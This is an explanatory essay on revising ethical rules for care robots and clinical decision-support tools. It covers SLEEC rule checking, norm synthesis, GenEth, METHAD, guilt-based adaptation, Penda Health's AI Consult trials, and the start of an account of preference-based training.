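When a trusted judgement conflicts with an accepted rule, people still need a method for deciding which to change. The best-known method in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person using it starts with considered judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that account for them. When the two conflict, the person may revise either one, for example by adding an exception to a principle that condemns something clearly right, or by reconsidering a judgement that fits no defensible principle and may be a prejudice. The process continues until the judgements and principles support one another, and a new case can restart it. A wider version also draws on background theories and facts about how people and institutions behave.

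The consultation over the 17-year-old went much like this, although Byrnes and Robinson don't use the term. The nurses accepted that staff may sometimes force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, but felt that forcing this patient would be wrong. The ethicist found a difference between the cases that justified both views, and the principle became narrower. The program built by the Andersons and Armen could revise its principle but not the experts' verdicts, so a mistaken verdict would have become part of the rule.

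Rawls excluded judgements that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. Most cranky comments would fail this test. A comment such as "STOP SHOWING ME THIS. STOP." is excellent evidence that something is wrong with an alert, but poor evidence about what the alert ought to do. The maintenance team can use angry comments to decide which alerts to check, and a calm conversation with the same nurse a week later can supply the judgement. Excluding hesitant judgements is more of a problem, because the kidney experiments suggest that hesitation is typical of close cases. Without those judgements, a rule has a firm basis in cases where almost everyone agrees but gives little guidance on close cases, where people most want it.

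The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that a set of judgements can be coherent and still consist only of prejudices. This is a real danger on a ward where everyone trained in the same place and works under the same pressures. The obvious defence is to consult people who are likely to disagree. For the rule about missed doses, that would mean asking residents who have refused a pill and doctors who receive the notifications, as well as the carers who cancel them.

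## Rewriting explicit rules from cases and logs

Once people agree that a rule gives the wrong result, someone has to rewrite it. A robot's rule needs exact exceptions and time limits, and a change that fixes one case can easily break another. Staff and engineers can rewrite the rule themselves and check the result with software, or an algorithm can infer a new rule from cases that people have already judged. The evidence on both approaches comes almost entirely from prototypes and simulations, which can show that a method works technically but provide little evidence about whether patients benefit.

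### The parts of a SLEEC rule

The rules for the ALMI care robot are written in SLEEC, a small language named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it is meant to express. A SLEEC rule starts with a trigger, an event such as a fall, and may include a guard, a further condition that must hold. The response comes next, usually with a time limit. It may be followed by defeaters, which are exceptions that replace the response with an alternative or, if they give none, cancel the rule. If several defeaters hold at once, the outermost one applies.

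Calinescu and colleagues describe how a group of ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users can write such rules. The group first lists the principles at stake, such as autonomy. For each principle it chooses a proxy, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for the principle. It then goes through the robot's capabilities and writes rules that connect them to the proxies. If the group can't find a workable combination of rules and capabilities, it should stop the project.

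The ALMI proxy for autonomy was assent, which the robot can detect through speech recognition. That choice caused problems later because not saying yes is different from saying no. The table gives the three sample rules in plain words.

| Trigger | Response | Defeater in the first draft | Defeater after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mealtime arrives | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind later | Unchanged |
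| Smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None | None |
| Person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes | If the person is responsive and does not assent, do not call for 1 minute |

### Two flaws in the fall rule

Suppose a resident falls at minute 0 and refuses a call. The first draft forbids the robot to call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds *a* minutes after the fall, the second rule requires a call by minute *a* + 2. If the ban lasts *B* minutes, the robot has no permitted time to call when *a* + 2 is less than *B*. With a four-minute ban, this happens for any alarm in the first two minutes after the fall. For example, an alarm at minute 1 requires a call by minute 3, but the ban lasts until minute 4. The robot then has to break one of its rules while the resident is lying on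 the floor of a building that may be on fire.

Calinescu and colleagues cut *B* to 1. Since *a* + 2 can't be less than 2, this removes the conflict. A ban of 2 minutes would also have removed it, so the revised rule protects the resident's refusal for one minute less than it could have. After the first minute, the rule no longer forbids the robot to call on behalf of a resident who has clearly said no, even when there is no fire.

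Another repair would keep the 4 minutes and add a defeater for the smoke alarm, because someone who refuses help after a fall has not refused rescue from a fire. Calinescu and colleagues describe something similar in the robot's guardrail, which gives a simultaneous smoke alarm priority over the ban. A logic tool can confirm that either repair removes the conflict, but choosing between them means deciding how much weight a refusal deserves.

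The second flaw was that an unconscious resident can't assent. Limiting the defeater to responsive people is a clear improvement, but the rule still treats every responsive person who doesn't assent as having refused. A resident with a head injury might groan, or answer "Are you okay?" with something unrelated. The robot would then hold off calling for a minute, and the rule wouldn't require it to call afterwards. Making explicit refusal a separate condition would solve this, if the speech recognition were good enough to detect it.

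The two edits are also different kinds of change. Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz (2018), in *Reasoning about Norms Revision*, call a change a relaxation if it leaves fewer ways to break the rules, a strengthening if it adds ways to break them without removing any, and an alteration otherwise. Shortening the ban is a relaxation. Adding the responsiveness condition is an alteration because it allows some calls that the old rule forbade and requires some that the old rule did not require. After relaxing a rule, a team should look mainly for harm that the old rule prevented. After an alteration, it should also check whether the rule now forbids or requires something it shouldn't.

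### Checking a rule set before release

Few people would spot the conflict between the fall and the fire by reading the rules, and a real robot may have dozens of rules. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for such problems automatically. It checks for situational conflicts, where rules clash only under certain circumstances, as in the fall and the fire, and vacuous conflicts, where they clash every time the trigger occurs. It also checks for redundant rules, which could be removed without allowing any new behaviour. A rule set is insufficient if the robot could obey all of it and still do something that people have listed as a concern, and over-restrictive if obeying it prevents something the robot is for. The tool checks for both.

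The unconscious resident is a case of over-restriction. The tool found it only because somebody had stated that the robot should be able to call for help on behalf of an unresponsive person. Reports from staff are most useful for harms that nobody has thought of, because those won't be on the list of concerns.

A conflict can involve more than two rules. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, give an abstract example that suits a care home. Suppose a refused dose requires a nurse to visit within five hours, a visit requires a message to the family within five hours, and a refused dose forbids any message to the family for ten hours. The second and third rules clash only if a nurse visits soon after the refusal. The first rule requires that visit, so under all three rules every refused dose leads to a breach. One family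 of tools compares rules in pairs and tracks their timing closely, while the tool that Kolyakov and colleagues describe translates the whole set into logic and searches for sequences of events that satisfy or break it.

Feng and colleagues explain that conflicts between rules should be fixed first because they distort the other checks. If one rule demands an action after a fall and another forbids it, no sequence of events that obeys both rules can include a fall. Any harm that begins with a fall then appears impossible, and any further rule about falls appears redundant.

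The checkers also treat the names in the rules as meaningless labels, so they do not flag a conflict between a rule that mutes notifications and one that warns the user when both apply at low battery. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of a system's capabilities were related, and it suggested that muting and warning contradict each other. Because language models make mistakes, a program removes suggestions that are logically inconsistent, and people review the rest.

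These tools do find faults in carefully written rules. In a study by Kolyakov and colleagues, eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a doctor and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for various systems, and the checks found 40 problems. The participants complained that the explanations were hard to use. For the conflict between the fall and the fire, the tool listed 15 sensor values, of which only three mattered. A later version showed only those three, and four practitioners who tried both versions resolved problems faster with the new one. The test was very small, though, and the new version also autocompleted their typing, which may explain some of the difference. The tool doesn't yet suggest repairs, so people still have to work out what the rule should be.

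Consistency checks will not fix vague words in a rule. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, discuss a rule that a robot should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. They replace the two "unless" clauses, which logicians read in more than one way, with a chain of if, then and else. They also score each type of clothing according to the user's preferences and count the user as dressed when the total reaches 0.8. A T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough together, and so is a nightgown (0.8), but a T-shirt alone is not. The robot estimates distress from the user's age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate.

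Assadi and Inverardi illustrate this with a case study and have not tried it on a ward. Their example shows how much a rule's ethics can depend on its definitions. A home could change the robot's behaviour considerably by raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, without rewording the rule. And if a fever or recent exercise raised an undressed resident's readings enough to count as high distress, the robot would open the curtains.

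### Putting a new rule into a running robot

A revised rule then goes into the guardrail, which is separate from the parts of the robot that learned from data. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a guardrail for an imagined robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. One component turns sensor readings into the conditions used in the rules, such as "the user is not exercising". A second runs the rules to work out what the robot must do. A third turns that into tasks, which replace the robot's planned ones. The rules are in a separate file, and engineers can upload a new version while the robot is working.

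De Sanctis and colleagues tested the guardrail on 750 randomly generated combinations of conditions, and it chose the expected obligation every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, including less than 2 to run the rules. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed below about 300 milliseconds for sets of up to around 300 clauses. Their own set has nine rules with about 23 clauses, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

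The perfect score shows that the software follows the rules, but not that the rules are good. When a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless one of three defeaters applies. If the patient has done too few repetitions, the robot encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen what they want to do. If they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Each defeater counts only if all the earlier ones hold too, so a patient who stops halfway because of pain gets encouragement first. De Sanctis and colleagues designed it this way to avoid needless interruptions, and they leave severe problems to the robot's other software.

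The same convention has a more worrying effect on the mealtime rule. Its last defeater alerts a nurse if the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), but it follows one defeater for patients who are asleep and another for patients in REM sleep, so the rule sends the alert only if the patient is also in REM sleep. A patient who is awake and at risk gets a reminder to eat. The 750 tests could not reveal this, because the expected answers followed the same convention. A diabetes nurse might well have noticed it, but the four experts who reviewed the rules were all researchers who had published on SLEEC, mostly from computer science.

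The experts sometimes disagreed with each other. One rule withholds a patient's data when the patient hasn't consented. Two experts thought this rule protected autonomy, while a third considered it a legal requirement that did nothing for autonomy. De Sanctis and colleagues followed the third. The choice affected only the rule's label and not the robot's behavior, but a label with the wrong reason could mislead whoever revises the rule later.

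The demonstration on a real humanoid robot, ARI, covered the exercise rule. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce ALMI's one-minute ban. Engineers can also introduce errors when they translate a revised rule into a guardrail. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for their revised fall rule as blocking a call unless the person assents or something more urgent happens. Taken literally, this would bring back the flaw with unconscious residents.

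Updating the guardrail also leaves the rest of the robot unchanged. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, the rules shape the training data too, so that the robot learns to tell a permitted call from a forbidden one. After a revision, the learned part would still reflect the old rule. The guardrail would presumably have to keep correcting it until somebody retrained it, and the log would fill with interventions unrelated to new problems on the ward.

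### Learning a norm from labelled traces

Sometimes a log shows that a rule defeats its own purpose. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a 10-kilometre road on which self-driving cars may not exceed 15 kilometres an hour, although the aim is for no car to spend more than 35 minutes there. Anyone comparing the logs with this aim would find that every car that keeps to the limit takes at least 40 minutes, and that a limit of 20 kilometres an hour would allow a journey of 30 minutes.

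Norm synthesis is an attempt to automate that kind of discovery. The algorithm receives traces, which are sequences of states from a log, each labelled as acceptable or unacceptable behaviour. It looks for a conditional norm that forbids or requires something from when a condition is met until a deadline is reached. The norm is correct if every unacceptable trace breaks it and no acceptable trace does.

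For example, suppose a fall robot's log contains two traces. In the first, a resident refuses a call and the robot calls anyway, and staff label the trace unacceptable. In the second, the resident refuses, the smoke alarm sounds and the robot calls, and staff label the trace acceptable. One norm that fits both traces is that after a refusal the robot must not call until a smoke alarm sounds, so the algorithm would have found the smoke alarm as the defeater that the ALMI rule lacked.

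*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) gives an acceptable trace, (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃), and an unacceptable one, (*s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃), that no conditional norm can separate. They differ only in that the first state occurs twice in the unacceptable trace. A conditional norm depends on which states occur and in what order, and repeating the first state changes neither, so the shorter trace breaks any norm that the longer one breaks.

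In a care home, *s*₁ might be "resident on the floor, not responding", recorded once a minute, followed by a call and the arrival of help. Staff may accept a wait of one minute but object to a wait of two, and the algorithm can't learn this from these traces. It could if the log also recorded how long the resident had been on the floor, because the first and second minutes would then be different states. The people who choose what the robot logs therefore affect which rules can be learned from it.

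Even when a suitable norm exists, finding it can be hard. Each distinct state in the log can belong to any combination of the condition, the forbidden behaviour and the deadline, or to none of them, which makes eight possibilities per state. Ten states allow over a billion combinations. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed norm against the traces is quick, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and such a method could also be used to solve a large class of other hard problems quickly.

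Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, called 3SAT, into a set of traces. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true". Each variable gets a "true" state and a "false" state. These appear between a state that switches the norm on and a state that the norm forbids, so a trace can be acceptable only if some state in between is a deadline, which switches the norm off. The traces' labels force the algorithm to pick exactly one of each variable's two states as a deadline. Each clause becomes an acceptable trace with its three options in the middle, so at least one of them must be a deadline. Any norm that fits all the traces therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

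A hospital would usually rather adjust a familiar rule than replace it. Minimal revision is the problem of deciding whether some norm within a given number of edits of the current one fits all the traces. This problem is also NP-complete. It is at least as hard as synthesis, because the two problems are the same when the permitted number of edits is large enough to reach any norm.

These results concern the worst case, and software often solves large instances of NP-complete problems in practice. The requirement that a norm fit every trace may be a bigger obstacle in hospitals. One mislabelled trace can rule out the right norm, and two identical traces with opposite labels rule out every norm. Such contradictions are likely, because people in the kidney experiments often reversed their own verdicts on close cases. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave for future work the search for norms that fit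 most of the traces. They also assume the traces are already labelled, so someone would have to decide what counts as acceptable before running the algorithm.

### GenEth and the verdicts of ethicists

Contradictory verdicts are useful to GenEth, a program that builds principles in dialogue with ethicists. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, argue that if two cases look identical but the right answers differ, the description must be missing something. Either the cases differ in a duty that nobody has listed, or they differ in degree and the scale is too coarse to show it. One of the verdicts could also be wrong. The program detects the contradiction, and the ethicists have to find the difference. The clinical ethicist who advised on the 17-year-old refusing his HIV drugs found a difference of this kind between a single forced dose and a lifetime of forced doses.

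An ethicist enters two possible actions, scores how far each satisfies or violates the relevant duties, and marks the better one. The program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's. Its principle consists of one or more sets of minimum differences, and an action counts as preferable if its differences meet all the minimums in at least one set. At first the minimums are so low that every action passes. The program raises them until the wrong actions fail. If a right action also fails, the program adds another set of minimums that the action meets. This is a form of inductive logic programming, in which a computer infers logical rules from positive and negative examples.

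Anderson and Anderson's worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should leave the driver alone. Leaving the driver alone scores 2 points higher than taking over on respect for the driver's autonomy and the same on everything else. The program infers that an action is preferable as long as it isn't 2 or more points worse for autonomy. In the second case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Taking over is 2 points worse for autonomy, so it fails the first principle. The program then revises the principle so that an action is also preferable if it is at least 1 point better at keeping to the lane.

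After four cases, the principle still selects whichever action better keeps the car in its lane, whatever the effect on safety. If the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, this part of the principle selects forcing the car back. Another part selects whichever action better prevents a collision, which here means leaving the driver alone. The principle therefore contradicts itself on this case, although it agrees with every case it was built from. Anderson and Anderson call its verdicts on untested cases provisional. The remedy is to enter more cases, but an ethicist must first think of a case like this one.

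In a later test, ethicists agreed with the system's answers to 123 of 140 questions, or 88 per cent. This is good evidence that the method can reproduce ethicists' judgement, but weaker evidence that the principles are right, because ethicists both supplied the training verdicts and marked the answers. Anderson and Anderson accept that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They also expect ethicists to agree more readily about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. Keeping machines out of disputed decisions is sensible, but it excludes many of the close cases where a ward would most like help.

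### METHAD, an adviser that learns weights

METHAD is a prototype adviser on clinical ethics that recommends for or against a treatment. It uses a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of 21 named points joined by 54 weighted links. Some points stand for facts about the case, such as the patient's capacity to decide or the likely gain in life expectancy, and others for the principles of autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm. A user answers 20 questions about the patient, the values pass along the links until they settle, and the result is a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

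A genetic algorithm sets METHAD's weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose recommendations are closest to the known answers, combines them, and occasionally adds a random change. The known answers came from 69 cases, most of them taken from textbooks and casebooks. Where a book gave no solution, the developers' ethics team supplied the decision it thought a clinical ethics committee would probably reach.

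During testing, the developers found a serious fault in how METHAD handled competent patients who refused a highly beneficial treatment, such as a Jehovah's Witness refusing a blood transfusion. Its score for treating them anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. Many of its training cases recommended treatment when the gain in life expectancy was large and side effects were few, and the algorithm had not learned that a refusal can outweigh these benefits. The developers reduced the error by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive.

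This revises the rule by example, since nobody wrote "unless a competent patient refuses". It may be the wrong method for a right that no medical benefit should override. More examples give autonomy more weight in the total, but a large enough benefit might still outweigh it in some untested case. A defeater would end the calculation as soon as a competent patient refused. Weights seem better suited to matters of degree, such as how much extra life would justify a painful treatment.

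METHAD agreed with the labels in 92 per cent of the cases it had trained on and 75 per cent of those it had not, which means it got roughly six of the about 23 cases in each test set wrong. Its developers think it would need hundreds more cases to be reliable. They left out justice, the fourth of the usual principles of medical ethics, because countries and philosophers disagree about what a fair distribution of care would be, so METHAD cannot help decide who should be treated first. The developers see it as a possible aid for training students or for informal guidance, and do not intend it to work unsupervised.

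### Guilt as a signal to stop

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues took a different approach, in which the robot changes its behaviour in use without working out a new principle. They had already built an ethical governor, or guardrail, for armed robots. In *An ethical adaptor*, Arkin and Ulam (2009) added a prototype component that uses simulated guilt to change the robot's later behaviour. Barker, summarising a New York Times report in *Robotic Guilt*, writes that the robot compares the damage it expected from a weapon with the damage that occurred. If the gap is large enough, its guilt level crosses a threshold and it stops using the weapon. Human criticism can also raise the level.

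Arkin and Ulam illustrated the adaptor with battlefield examples but believed it would also work in areas such as eldercare. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (2016), Arkin, Ulam and Wagner likewise argue that eldercare robots and robot nannies should be held to moral standards. However, Arkin told the technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to adopt his designs.

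A care robot that helps residents wash could apply the same idea by comparing the distress it expected with the distress it observed. It would stop after a bad enough mismatch, without waiting for a committee. But it would learn only to stop, not that the resident hates cold water or wants a woman to help her. Stopping can also be dangerous in care, unlike in most decisions about weapons. If a fall-detection robot's guilt value rose with every false alarm, it might eventually stop calling for help. The adaptor needs no labelled cases, but its designers still decide in advance what counts as harm, how much of it to expect and where to put the threshold.

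### A reminder robot that can bend its rules

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, combined fixed rules with a library of judged cases. Their simulated robot reminds a resident to take medicine. It must obey the resident's instructions, and it must report to a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot may break a rule if the verdicts on the three most similar cases in the library support doing so and the breach fits its "character", a group of settings for how much weight it gives to autonomy and wellbeing and how much risk it accepts.

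A home could revise this robot by changing its character or editing a case. The log identifies the cases behind each decision, so a carer who objects to what the robot did can trace it to a particular verdict, which is much easier than finding the cause in a network's weights. The character settings are fairly crude, however, because none would make the robot lenient about a blood-pressure drug and strict about a painkiller. A home might have good reasons to want that for a particular resident.

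Ramanayake and Nallur tested four versions of the robot's character in six situations, in all of which the resident kept putting the robot off. When a missed dose could be fatal, as with insulin, every version alerted the care worker as soon as the resident had acknowledged a reminder and still not taken the medicine. The versions differed most over a painkiller. One that favoured autonomy and tolerated risk eventually recorded the missed dose and left the resident alone. Another favoured autonomy just as strongly but avoided risk, so it kept reminding the resident and neither recorded nor reported the missed dose. Repeated reminders are an odd way to respect someone's autonomy, although the settings that produced them look reasonable.

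Two ethicists rated all the behaviours from 1 to 5. Only one of their 48 ratings was below 3, and it was for a version that kept repeating its reminders. The ratings are encouraging, but the resident was a simple program that always behaved the same way, and Ramanayake and Nallur say that the system isn't meant for real use.

The verdicts in the library all came from one practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care. One of the ethicists thought the robot deferred too much to this practitioner. After two missed doses of a moderately important drug, every version alerted the care worker, as the practitioner advised. The ethicist gave the two versions that most favoured autonomy only a 3, arguing that they should have sided with the resident even against the practitioner's advice. Because the library contains only one practitioner's verdicts, the robot cannot detect that this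 case is contested.

None of these projects used verdicts from patients or residents. Override logs would provide labels with far less work than ethicists or casebooks require, but they also come from staff, and they mix considered objections with overrides made in haste or as workarounds. A care home could instead ask residents, relatives and carers to judge the same few dozen cases, and keep each group's verdicts separate. An algorithm could learn from the cases on which the groups agree. Where they disagree, a single averaged label would hide that residents and carers want different things from the robot, and people would have to settle that disagreement before anyone rewrote the rule.

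## Revising clinical tools built on language models

An engineer can change the fall robot's behavior by editing one rule, but a tool built on a language model has no complete list of rules to edit. A language model is software that has learned to produce text from a vast collection of existing text. Staff feedback can change such a tool in at least four places, which differ in who controls them and in how predictable the effects of a change are.

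### Where feedback can enter

The easiest part to change is the system prompt, the instructions that the software sends to the model with every request. It can contain a written policy, local treatment guidelines, or a description of what the clinic can and can't do. A hospital or its vendor can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, but the effect is hard to predict from the wording. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 searched real patients' medication lists for dangerous combinations. Established checking software found 85 combinations that could disturb the heart's rhythm, and GPT-4 found 8. When the researchers asked about that risk specifically, GPT-4 found 19. Its answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same request.

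Developers can also supply examples of good answers, or have the software look up relevant documents and past cases. A new example takes effect at once, like a new case in the reminder robot's library, but the model may copy more of it than the writer intended. Some products also have a memory, which stores details from a user's earlier conversations and adds them to later requests. Ordinary use then changes the tool's behaviour without anyone approving each change, so the tool is adaptive even if its model is locked.

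Conventional software controls when the language model is consulted and which of its answers interrupt staff. A hospital and its vendor can adjust these triggers and thresholds within days. They can also run the new settings on records of past visits to estimate how many alerts would appear, though not how staff would respond.

Training changes the numbers that make up a model, so only someone with access to them can train it. Artsi and colleagues list three options for a hospital: license a ready-made cloud model, fine-tune an open model locally, or buy a commercial service for one task. Only a hospital that runs an open model has full control over how the model is trained. The developer of a proprietary model decides what to train it on and when to release the result.

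| Route | Who can change it | Usual speed | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy or system prompt | Hospital or vendor | Hours, plus testing | Low without tests on many cases |
| Stored examples | Hospital or vendor | Hours, plus testing | Better for similar cases than for different ones |
| Memory | Users, through ordinary use | Immediate | Low, because each user's memory differs |
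| Triggers and alert thresholds | Hospital and vendor | Days | Good for the number of alerts, lower for staff responses |
| Training on preferences | Model developer, or a hospital with an open model | Weeks or months | Low, because any answer may change |

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, explain that uncertainty about a general-purpose model comes from its original training data, how it was adapted, and its fit with the task and the clinic. Staff can't tell from a bad answer which of these needs attention. If a tool keeps recommending a drug that the pharmacy doesn't stock, adding one line to the prompt may be enough. If it changes its answer whenever a patient argues, the cause may be in its training, which the hospital can't change.

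### How clinicians changed AI Consult

The best-documented case of staff feedback changing a clinical tool built on a language model comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, which the Kenyan safety review in Section 2 examined, sends a clinical officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns comments on them. Penda has revised the prompt, the examples and the triggers, but it doesn't train the model.

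In the first version of Penda's tool, released in February 2024, clinicians had to press a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that early users found the replies too long for a busy clinic. Penda added a prompt that asked for no more than a paragraph, and clinicians chose it for 61 per cent of their requests over the next eight months. Penda's technology team also found that adding too many instructions to a prompt made the answers narrower and less accurate. Use of the tool rose from 4 to 47 per cent of visits. However, some clinicians didn't consult it when they felt sure, so it couldn't catch the mistakes they made with confidence.

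The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda decided when the tool should interrupt. The team first considered checking the notes only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks the notes whenever the clinician fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves on. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decision.

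One fault in this design lay in what triggered a check, not in the model's medical knowledge. If a red alert appeared while a clinician was still typing, acknowledging it triggered another check of the notes. The tool then flagged the unfinished notes with another red alert. Engineers broke the cycle by stopping acknowledgements from triggering checks.

Penda set the alert thresholds mainly through the prompt, which defines each colour and gives examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, trigger a red alert because a clinician can't examine a patient properly without them. At first, gaps in the patient's history also triggered many red alerts. Korom and colleagues write that these alerts were "not unreasonable", but acting on all of them would have drastically changed how clinicians took notes, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. This was an ethical choice because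 Penda accepted that the tool would let some incomplete histories pass in return for fewer interruptions.

During the first month of use, Penda collected more complaints through surveys and online discussions. It then changed the prompt to stop the tool from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't perform. Observers who sat with clinicians at every clinic found that the tool's advice arrived too late to be useful when many people used it at once, a problem earlier testing had missed. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average wait below three seconds.

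### The 2025 study and the trial that followed

Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the second version at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave about half the clinicians at each clinic access to it. For the others, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have shown. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, the 57 clinicians with access handled 20,589 visits and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group the notes came from.

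In the main period, which began on 1 March, clinicians with access to the tool made 32 per cent fewer errors in taking histories, 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests, 16 per cent fewer in diagnosis and 13 per cent fewer in treatment. The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Errors were still very common by the panel's standard. The published figures imply that treatment errors occurred in over half of the visits without the tool and about half of those with it.

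The reduction in treatment errors during the first month had been only 4 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Many clinicians were not acting on red alerts, so Penda used the log to change their behaviour as well as the tool. It began to coach them and told each one how often their visits were "left in red", meaning that the last alert was still red, and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits left in red fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with access but stayed at 40 per cent in shadow mode.

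The measure is flawed because a visit left in red could mean that the clinician missed the alert, ignored it or had a good reason to disagree. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting up everything. The tool probably needed an exception for patients who can't keep tablets down, but the alerts would still have lowered the clinician's ranking.

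Clinicians can also satisfy the tool by improving the notes more than the care. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Physicians who rated the visits found that the tool had reduced treatment errors by 13 per cent. When two OpenAI models rated the visits instead, the reductions were 19 and 21.5 per cent. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

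Physicians who examine the patients could provide a better check than physicians who read notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar kind of tool at two Nigerian clinics. In Korom and colleagues' study at Penda, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could easily have been due to chance, and only about 40 per cent of patients answered.

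*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial, begun on 22 April 2025, that was designed to measure patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as having failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients with the tool and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial was big enough to detect a halving of failures, so a large benefit is unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

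The notes were better again. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged 92 per cent of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians rejected the advice in 23 per cent of these cases. The panel thought the clinician's decision to follow, partly follow or reject the advice was justified in only 28 per cent. If Penda had treated every rejected alert as a reason for a more lenient threshold, it would probably have weakened many good alerts.

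An average over two weeks can also hide a rare but important benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A child sent home with such a defect might not have visibly worsened within 14 days. Still, Robert Korom went further than the trial supports when he told TIME that the 2025 findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda".

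### Experts who write a policy together

Penda's clinical team wrote the specifications for AI Consult and tried to make it fail before it was used in patient visits. Researchers have begun to build software for this kind of work. *PolicyPad* (2025), by Kevin Feng, Tzu-Sheng Kuo and colleagues, describes a shared workspace in which experts draft a policy together while each tests how a model behaves under it. In an evaluation with 22 experts in mental health and law, working in eight groups, the tool helped them collaborate, test and revise quickly, and they came up with new policy ideas.

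Suppose one such group writes a policy that a chatbot must give a crisis number whenever a user mentions self-harm. A therapist might then play a user who hurt herself ten years ago and wants help explaining the scars to her daughter. If the chatbot replies only with the crisis number, the group can see that the policy needs to distinguish present danger from past events. The ethicists working with GenEth refined their principles in much the same way, by finding cases that the current version got wrong.

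Workshops like these can show that experts can write a policy they find acceptable, but not that patients do better under it. The test results also apply only to the model the experts used. If the developer replaces that model, the same policy may produce different behaviour, so the group should keep its test cases and rerun them.

### How approval becomes behaviour

Most people who judge a language model's answers choose the better of two answers or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than draft policies. In Willison (2025), OpenAI describes taking a model trained on general text and training it further on examples of ideal responses. Developers then commonly use people's preferences in two steps.

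People first compare pairs of answers to the same request. From their choices, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

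The developer then tunes the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average *r* − *β* × *D*

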